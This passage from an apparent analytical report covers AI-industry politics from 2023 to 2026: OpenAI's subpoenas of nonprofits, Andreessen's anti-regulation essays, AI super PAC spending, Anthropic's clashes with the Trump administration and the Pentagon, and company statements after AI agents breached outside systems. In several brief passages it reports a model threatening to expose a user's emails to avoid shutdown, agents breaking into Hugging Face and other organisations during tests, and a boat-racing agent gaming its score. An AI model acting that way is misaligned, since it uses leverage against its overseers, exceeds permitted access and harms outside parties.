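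Kwon replied that the subpoena was an ordinary part of Musk's lawsuit to stop OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups that had become involved. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to fit it with other rules. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode.

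OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. One was the Midas Project, a small watchdog group run by Tyler Johnston. He said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. He also said he would gladly have answered a simple question about whether Musk was paying him.

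OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask Encode about any funding from Musk, since Encode had chosen to take part in the case. That does not explain why OpenAI also demanded Calvin's messages about SB 53, which had nothing to do with the restructuring. A small organisation that receives such a demand faces legal costs and worried partners, even if lawyers drafted it broadly out of habit.

Some of the criticism came from people who knew OpenAI well. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and said he was possibly risking his career by saying so. Helen Toner, a former board member, accused OpenAI's policy staff of dishonesty and intimidation. In its letters, OpenAI had presented itself as welcoming debate about safety laws, and its subpoenas gave critics a reason to doubt that, whatever its lawyers had intended. No poll measured what the episode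 did to OpenAI's reputation.

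## Manifestos against regulation and the campaign money behind them, 2023–2026

The best-known essays against AI regulation are by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm invests in AI startups, and its founders have put tens of millions of dollars into electing candidates who share their views. Their side did badly in the closest races of 2026, but several positions from the essays had already become federal policy in 2025, before the founders' AI election committee had spent much.

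### Andreessen's case

Andreessen (2023) published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023, three weeks after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

In the essay, Andreessen credits human intelligence with most of the progress people have made. He argues that if AI adds to that intelligence, it should help with nearly everything. Every child could have a patient tutor, for example, and every scientist a tireless assistant.

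He then answers five fears about AI. He argues that AI will not decide to kill people, because it is a program that people own and control, without the drives that evolution gave animals. He says it will not cause lasting unemployment, because higher productivity lowers prices and creates demand for other work. Nor will it concentrate wealth, in his view, because its makers earn the most by selling to everyone. He worries more about rules against harmful output than about the output itself, because officials and activists would keep widening them. He accepts that criminals will misuse AI but says existing laws already ban most of what they would do.

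Andreessen wanted companies of every size to build AI as fast as they could, with no government protection for the large ones. He also wanted open-source models to spread freely and the United States to stay ahead of China.

His answer to the first fear no longer holds up well. Software can do harm that nobody asked for without being alive or having evolved, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into outside systems in 2026. He also complained that people who predicted extinction offered no testable hypothesis. That was reasonable in 2023 and is still partly true. Developers now test models for particular dangerous abilities, but those tests cannot establish how likely extinction is.

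Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October. It declares beliefs more than it argues for them. He opens by telling readers they "are being lied to" about technology. He calls it a form of murder when slowing AI leads to deaths it could have prevented, and he lists "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among his enemies. The newsletter Faster, Please!, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, found nothing to disagree with. The blog Pixel Envy, in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, objected that such absolute framing leaves no room for disagreement or fact-checking. The objection is fair, because anyone who accepts that slowing AI is murder cannot ask whether a particular safety test is worth a month's delay.

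### Baptists and bootleggers

The most influential part of the 2023 essay is its account of why people ask for regulation. Andreessen borrowed it from the economist Bruce Yandle, who wrote in 1983 about laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the laws too because they removed legal competition for a day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality.

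In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI could cause a disaster. The bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from startups and open-source competitors. He expects the bootleggers to win because they are more cynical and understand the details better. His example is the banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with "too big to fail" banks, but the biggest banks came out larger.

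This is a more careful version of the regulatory capture argument because it allows that some people who want rules are sincere. It also explains how a sincere essay can serve an insincere purpose. But it doesn't show whether the danger is real, since alcohol did ruin some families regardless of who made money from the Sunday laws.

If the argument is right, large companies will ask for rules that burden small ones most. Altman's licensing plan fits this fairly well, despite its exemption for weaker models. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 fits badly, because the law's main duties apply only to large developers.

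OpenAI's behavior is even harder for the theory to explain. By 2025 Altman had dropped his call for a licensing agency, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding the same anti-regulation committee as Andreessen. A defender of the theory could say that bootleggers switch sides when rules start to look expensive. That may be true, but a theory that fits both asking for rules and opposing them can't be tested, which was Andreessen's objection to predictions of extinction.

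The theory also applies to opposition to regulation, where people who sincerely believe in technological progress can give cover to investors who would profit from having no rules.

### "Little Tech" and a milder essay from Meta

Andreessen insisted that his manifesto was not political, which Meyer (2023) promptly disputed in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Nine months later, he and his co-founder Horowitz took an openly political position in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, which they named "Little Tech", and promised to support politicians who supported startups and oppose those who didn't. Eleven days later, in *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), a podcast episode about the Agenda, they announced that they would back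 Donald Trump.

Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, pointed out that the firm had already put nearly $50 million into political committees, most of it into Fairshake, which represents the cryptocurrency industry. The founders could answer that startups struggle with compliance costs that barely affect large companies. But they later went into politics alongside the president of OpenAI, a company worth close to $1 trillion by 2026, which makes it harder to believe they were only defending small companies.

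Mark Zuckerberg's *Personal Superintelligence*, an essay of about 600 words published on 30 July 2025, is much gentler and doesn't call for legislation or attack regulators. Meta's chief executive writes that AI more capable than humans is now in sight, and that Meta wants to give it to individuals to use for their own goals. He says others in the industry, whom he doesn't name, want to use it to automate all valuable work and leave people living on a "dole". Unlike Andreessen, he says the technology will raise new safety concerns, and that Meta will have to be careful about which models it releases openly.

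Zuckerberg's interest is still easy to see. He predicts that glasses that see and hear what their wearer does will become people's main computers, and Meta sells smart glasses. The essay appeared on the day Meta reported its quarterly results. Within a month, Meta announced a committee to spend money on California's state elections.

### Do optimists get more credit?

Critics accuse both optimists and pessimists of self-interest, but the accusation is easier to make against an optimist. People expect an investor to say that his investments are good and should be left unregulated. The experiments on speaking against one's interest suggest that an optimistic essay should earn its author very little trust.

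It may still persuade readers. The op-eds that Coppock and colleagues tested were libertarian too, and they shifted readers' views. An author with a financial stake can also have a good argument, and Andreessen's point about compliance costs deserves an answer regardless of his investments.

Large donations do not establish trust either. An investor who cared only about returns might spend $25 million to avoid regulation. Anthropic's political donations are a little more informative, since the laws it supports would bind the company. They are still ambiguous, because Anthropic already does much of what those laws require.

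### Who paid for what

The money moved mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

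Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Brockman and his wife promised $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). On the other side, Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave a related nonprofit millions more, including one gift of $20 million, but barred the use of that money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The condition has limited force, because a group that receives money for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns.

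The spending figures below come from federal filings up to 11 November 2026, which PaidForPolitics compiled in *AI & data centers*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending for and against federal candidates | $36.0 million | $26.8 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $15.0 million for |
| General election spending in races with a declared winner | $6.8 million | $1.1 million |
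| Share of that spending that backed the winner | 69% | 77% |

Smaller groups brought total spending by AI committees to $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). About $50 million of this helped Democrats and $29 million Republicans. The donors gave much more than the committees spent on candidates, contributing over $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

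These figures leave out state elections, where Meta focused its efforts. Meta put $20 million into the California committee and set up another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state politics that year.

The public could not always see where the money came from or where it went. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

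### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. An early advertisement attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that serves the federal immigration police, although Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's donors. The advertisement contained little about AI.

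Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had defeated its target, but voters did not choose an opponent of regulation. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Public First had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and lost, so the result does not show that money decided the race.

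The attack may have been meant mainly to warn other legislators. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes the committees' aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Any deterrent effect would be hard to detect, because a legislator who quietly decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record. Bores thought the spending had instead "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

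### The midterms

After the primary, the AI committees became much more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It even spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Hashim and Irwin.

Among competitive races, it spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Stan puts the committees' spending on Graham at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts AI spending on her at nearly $4.1 million. Public First had mixed results. Gabe Evans, a Colorado congressman it opposed, lost, but so did a Republican it had helped in an Alabama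 primary, who was defeated in November.

Both networks' win rates exceed 44%, the share of all outside general election money that backed winners according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), but the comparison overstates their success. Big Republican groups lost almost everywhere, which pulled the average down, and the AI networks put much of their money on candidates who were going to win anyway. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White describes crypto committees doing the same to reward loyal politicians and improve the committees' own record.

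Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping them in key races. The result was bad for Leading the Future, but the election was about much more than AI, so a Republican who lost with the group's support might well have lost anyway.

Some of its donors had given up before the vote. Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to make a second $25 million donation, because the first had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). A spokesman for the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted giving at all. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. OpenAI's employees had objected to Brockman's donations. The donations mattered for the company's credibility because OpenAI's president was co-funding a campaign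 against the politician who wrote a safety law while Altman was publicly supporting outside auditors and a slower pace.

### What reached federal policy

Andreessen did much better with the executive branch than with voters.

| Position in the 2023 essays | Federal policy from 2025 |
|---|---|
| Let companies build without prior approval | Trump cancelled President Biden's AI order in January 2025; since June 2026 the government has asked for voluntary tests before release |
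| Let open-source models spread | The AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models |
| Do not police what AI says | A July 2025 order told agencies not to buy "woke" models, so the government set its own conditions on output |
| Stay ahead of China | The Action Plan made this its central aim |

Vice-President JD Vance also made a version of the bootlegger argument at a Paris summit in February 2025. He said that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Vance, himself a former venture capitalist, had made a similar point before taking office, so he did not necessarily get it from Andreessen.

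Election spending cannot explain most of these policies. Leading the Future launched a month after the Action Plan came out. In December 2023, Trump had already promised to cancel Biden's order, so the founders' 2024 endorsement did not persuade him to do it. Support for open models was not purely Republican either, since Biden's Commerce Department advised in July 2024 against restricting them for the time being.

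Gifts to Trump himself are a more plausible influence. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., in 2025. Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's gifts to the president brought clear "returns" in policy. The group campaigns for stricter rules on political money, so it has its own reason to conclude that the gifts bought policy. The order of events is consistent with its account, but also with donors rewarding a president who already agreed with them.

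Appointments probably explain more of the detail. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to become a White House adviser on AI and worked on the Action Plan. Scott Kupor, one of the firm's managing partners, went to run the federal personnel office. Andreessen also had personal access, and said he spent about half his time at Trump's Florida home after the 2024 election. People in these positions can influence wording and priorities more directly than they could through essays or donations. The essays may have helped by showing the incoming administration who its allies were and giving those allies a common vocabulary.

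Leading the Future's main goal, a federal law overriding state AI rules, does not appear in Andreessen's 2023 essays. Passing such a law required Congress, so having allies in the White House was not enough. The Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill in July 2025, and Congress had not passed a replacement by the November 2026 elections.

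## Anthropic's public disputes with the Trump administration, 2025–2026

Anthropic publicly opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, which Microsoft, Meta and others in the industry wanted. Over the next nine months, its leaders clashed with the Trump administration twice more, over an essay about fear of AI and over the military's use of Claude. The company risked mainly political goodwill in the policy arguments but contracts and customers in the military dispute, so the military dispute is better evidence of what happens when a company backs its statements with something it can lose.

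### The op-ed against the moratorium

A moratorium in President Trump's 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. On 5 June 2025, Dario Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in a *New York Times* op-ed, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He granted that a patchwork of state laws might be a burden and weaken the United States against China. But he thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that a ban without a federal plan would leave the public without state or federal protection. Quartz reported that he wanted Congress and the White House to set a transparency standard for AI companies instead.

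Amodei gave readers some reason to believe him. The moratorium would have spared Anthropic from state rules, and it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). He also described a test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to reveal a user's private emails to avoid a shutdown. Few executives volunteer such facts about a product they have just released, and CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* mentioned the test near the top of the article.

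The same day, the Senate Commerce Committee released its own version of the moratorium, which used $500 million in new broadband money to pressure states, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Inside Privacy reported that the moratorium's opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about its effect on state privacy and children's online safety laws. At the end of June, she agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, to cut it to five years and exempt some state laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, dismissed their deal as "just another giveaway to tech companies", according to IAPP.

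Blackburn soon abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell, Ed Markey and Susan Collins in proposing to remove the moratorium. The Senate voted 99–1 to do so at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

That margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Once the compromise had failed, even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium, and Thom Tillis, who opposed the whole budget bill, cast the only vote against removal, as PBS reported. A day earlier, a five-year moratorium had still looked possible. Blackburn's change of mind decided the matter, and Republican state officials had made it easier for her party to follow her.

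The op-ed played only a small part in the moratorium's defeat. The attorneys general and state legislators had written to Congress before it appeared. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, not about models that threaten their users. Cruz blamed the defeat on opponents including China, Governor Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader, and PBS's account of his list does not mention Anthropic. Amodei probably helped most by showing that AI companies disagreed, which made it harder to present the moratorium as something the whole industry needed. He also put Anthropic at odds with two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks.

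### Clark's essay and Sacks's charge

On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published a conference speech as an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature". Clark writes that developers grow these systems more than they design them, and that Anthropic's latest model sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool.

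Clark recalls an experiment that he and Amodei described at OpenAI in 2016. An AI system steering a boat in a racing game never finished the course, because it could score more points by driving in circles, hitting walls and catching fire. Clark thinks today's language models have the same basic problem, since they too pursue goals that only roughly match what people want. He says he is "deeply afraid", though also optimistic that people can make the technology work for them. He wants the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and AI systems that act against human wishes, but he doesn't ask for licences or a pause.

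Marginal Revolution's *We Turned the Light On—and the AI Looked Back* (2025) called the essay "remarkable" and unlike what technology leaders usually write. Sacks, who is also a venture capitalist, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also called the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, wrote that the frustration behind the post had been building for months.

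There is a serious argument behind Sacks's short post. Frightened voters are more willing to accept new rules. Clark had written that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and that people should have policy ideas ready when one comes. Anthropic already had such ideas and was good at getting them into law. It had won changes to SB 1047, opposed the moratorium and endorsed SB 53, which Newsom signed two weeks before the essay appeared. Anthropic already did much of what SB 53 requires, so the law could cost a less prepared competitor much more.

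SB 53's exemption for smaller companies doesn't fully answer this argument. It protects a startup only until the startup outgrows it, and legislators can lower the threshold later. Many other state laws have no such exemption. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force in mid-2025 and nearly 1,000 more proposals, and complying with them all is hardest for small companies. The argument can also hold even if Clark is sincere, as Andreessen's "Baptists" were.

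Sacks's charge is weakest in calling Anthropic "principally responsible". States had their own reasons to regulate deepfakes and protect children, and 17 Republican governors had their own reasons to defend state powers. SB 53 is also a poor example of regulatory capture so far, because Anthropic's main rivals can afford to comply just as easily. Sacks's argument works better as a warning about where safety laws could lead than as a description of the laws Anthropic had backed. The separate question of whether Anthropic's own warnings also help to sell Claude came up again over Amodei's 2026 essays on slowing AI development.

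Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In a longer reply published later that month, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption, and that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were its customers. The argument about customers is a good answer for startups that buy AI models, but less convincing for any that hope to build a competing one.

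Amodei spent much of his reply describing Anthropic's good relations with the administration. He praised remarks by Vice-President JD Vance, described the moratorium as a single amendment on which the company and the administration had disagreed, and listed White House events that Anthropic's executives had attended. He also cited a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute that found Claude less politically biased than most competing models. 404 Media presented the reply as a promise to the administration that Anthropic's AI was not woke.

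Amodei did not mention Clark's essay or defend its argument about fear. That was prudent, but anyone who read both texts would have found the company much less worried when addressing the White House. He also cited a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon as evidence of good relations. Four months later, Anthropic was in a much more damaging dispute over its work for the Pentagon.

### Amodei refuses the Pentagon's terms

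US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon, which the administration had renamed the Department of War, asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on the two sides' emails and sworn statements.

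Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

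Amodei refused publicly two days later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that current AI was not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary. On surveillance, he argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He also pointed out that Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

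Hegseth had named the penalty before Amodei wrote the statement. Anthropic therefore stood to lose much more from it than from an essay on AI risk, which makes the statement a more credible sign of the company's commitment. Anthropic could also have accepted a vaguer compromise and called it a success. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's last offer included "legalese" that would have let the department ignore the safeguards at will.

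The Pentagon had a reasonable case for wanting different terms. Elected governments decide how to fight wars, and a supplier that restricts how its product is used also has a say in what those restrictions mean. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes Michael's alarm at how much the military depended on one company. These are good reasons to find another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition.

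On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and declared that no military contractor could do any business with it, even work unrelated to defence. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic promised to sue and told customers that Hegseth had no power to impose such a broad ban. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei told CBS "we are patriotic Americans".

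### OpenAI's contract and the leaked memo

Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted "any lawful use" but said the contract made clear that domestic surveillance would be unlawful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*). Critics replied that the government considers it legal to buy Americans' data in bulk, which was the gap Amodei had described. OpenAI later conceded that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and Altman presented stronger wording the following Tuesday. Anthropic's refusal therefore helped tighten the limits in a competitor's contract.

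On the evening of the announcement, Amodei sent more than 2,000 employees a 1,600-word memo, according to The Decoder. He called OpenAI's agreement "safety theater", the company's staff "gullible" and some of its supporters "Twitter morons". He wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", as he said Altman had. Futurism noted that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

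The memo leaked on 4 March, while Anthropic was trying to settle its dispute with the administration. The day before, Amodei had told an investor conference that the company would try its "very best" to do so, The Information reported. On the morning of the leak, Michael emailed him that "we are very close here" on contract language. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* that White House officials were also looking for a way to calm things down, and that the memo infuriated the administration. The day after the leak, Michael announced that there was no active negotiation.

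The dates don't support Albergotti's further report that the memo encouraged officials to go through with the supply-chain designation. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and the court found no sign that anyone in government knew about the memo by then. The memo may have ended the talks, but there are other possible causes. A source told Axios that Hegseth's bottom line was still "all lawful uses" (*How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived*, 2026), and Anthropic sued on 9 March, which gave the Pentagon another reason to stop talking.

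Amodei apologised for the memo's tone on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). He said that he had written the memo on a difficult day and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", but he did not specify which of its claims he no longer believed. The same day, in an apparent response to Amodei, Altman said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they disliked who was in power.

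In one respect, the memo makes Amodei's public refusal more credible. People usually write more frankly to colleagues than to the public, and Amodei also told his employees that Anthropic had kept to its limits on principle. Albergotti thought such a memo was bound to leak, so Amodei may have had outside readers in mind, but he is unlikely to have insulted so many of them on purpose.

For a week, the public argument had been about surveillance and autonomous weapons, where Anthropic had a strong case. The memo's tone hurt Anthropic by shifting the argument to Trump's vanity and Altman's honesty. It also insulted OpenAI employees, many of whom had signed letters supporting Anthropic's limits. They seem to have forgiven the insult quickly, as employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic on 13 March.

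### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two procurement laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Blocked the wider government ban for the time being |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC | Refused to suspend the designation during the case |
| 27 August | California | Ruled the government-wide ban and one designation unlawful |
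| 25 September | Washington, DC | Upheld the other designation by 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable risk. Two days later, he told Amodei that they were very close to a deal. The government had also dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation. Anthropic had shown that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it.

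Anthropic's public statements were important to both sides of this case. In his memo, Michael complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the government included Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in the official record of its decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the complaint about the press as evidence of retaliation. If Anthropic had refused privately, it might have provoked the administration less but would have had a weaker free speech claim.

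The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April, it called the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk" and was reluctant to manage military technology during a war with Iran. In September, the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk under a 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). One of the three judges, Karen Henderson, dissented.

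On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

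### What the refusal gained and what it cost

The refusal was popular, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026) reported that the refusal brought Claude "a flood of new users" but gave no number. Supporters chalked messages of encouragement outside Anthropic's headquarters. Senator Chris Coons said in his office's *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026) that "vast majorities" of Americans supported limits like Anthropic's, but his statement is not polling evidence.

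The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists twelve briefs backing Anthropic between 12 and 17 March. They came from groups that rarely agree, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges. Technology trade associations also backed Anthropic. Many of these supporters were defending free speech or fair treatment of contractors, so their briefs don't show that they agreed with Amodei about AI.

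Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had moved to stop using Claude. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. Insiders told Axios that the losses could reach tens of billions over the coming years. Anthropic had a legal reason to emphasise its losses, and nobody has published a total for its actual losses.

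Anthropic suffered less damage than Hegseth had threatened, for several reasons. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep offering Claude to every customer except the Pentagon. S&P Global reported that a government lawyer conceded on 24 March that Hegseth's post banning contractors from all business with Anthropic had no legal effect. The government also still wanted the technology. The military used Claude in operations against Iran after the ban, and by April White House officials were discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with Amodei.

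Anthropic's product was hard to replace, so it could refuse a powerful customer when a weaker company might have had to give in. But Amodei could not have known in February that the courts would block much of the ban or that Microsoft would keep selling Claude. The refusal is therefore much better evidence of sincerity than the op-ed or Clark's essay, at least on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would give up revenue over the other risks its leaders write about. The political damage also lasted longer than the public excitement. The designation that the appeals court upheld was still in force in November, and Anthropic warned investors about political backlash in its share prospectus.

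## Company statements after AI agents broke into outside systems, 2026

Most of what AI companies publish about risk concerns dangers that may come later or laws proposed by others, but in July 2026 OpenAI had to explain damage its own AI agents had already done. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also admitted that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests.

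### Research on admitting a failure

The communication scholar Timothy Coombs developed situational crisis communication theory, the best-known theory of how organisations should respond to a crisis. It bases the response on how much people blame the organisation. They blame it little if it is a victim, for instance of sabotage, somewhat more if its equipment fails unexpectedly, and most if it could have prevented the harm. A record of similar failures increases the blame. Coombs advises organisations to tell people first how to protect themselves, and then to choose a reply that matches the blame. An explanation may be enough after an accident, but a preventable failure calls for an apology or compensation.

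Researchers mostly test the theory by giving participants a description of a crisis and varying its cause or the company's reply. Liang Ma and Mengqi Zhan combined the results of such studies in 2016 and found that a company's reputation depended strongly on how responsible people thought it was for the crisis, and less on whether it gave the reply the theory recommends.

A company can also choose when to speak. Lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when they reveal a weakness in their own case before the other side does. In 1993, Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle gave mock jurors versions of a criminal trial in which a damaging fact about the defendant never came up, the prosecutor revealed it, or the defence mentioned it first. The fact did less harm when the defence mentioned it first, apparently because jurors then found the defence more credible. In 2005, Laura Arpan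 and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found much the same for companies. Participants trusted a company more when it broke the news of its own crisis, and those who trusted it more also thought the crisis was less severe.

An-Sofie Claeys and Verolien Cauberghe later found that an apology helped a company mainly when somebody else had broken the news. Disclosing bad news first also stops working if the audience sees it as a tactic. In a 2003 mock-trial experiment, the benefit disappeared once the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic to jurors. The Institute for Public Relations warns in a review of crisis research that the field's newest findings need more testing. None of these experiments involved an AI company.

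### OpenAI's statements, July to October

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, about a week after the attack peaked, that its own agents were responsible. A day later, OpenAI was the first to reveal this publicly, without waiting to see whether Hugging Face's investigators would trace the agents.

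On 21 July, OpenAI published a statement titled *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026), which makes it sound as though the two companies had simply decided to work together. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and gave a fair amount of technical detail, but did not apologize. It also invited security teams to apply for access to its models, so part of the statement reads like an advertisement for the abilities that caused the incident. Sam Altman called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" in his own post that day, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

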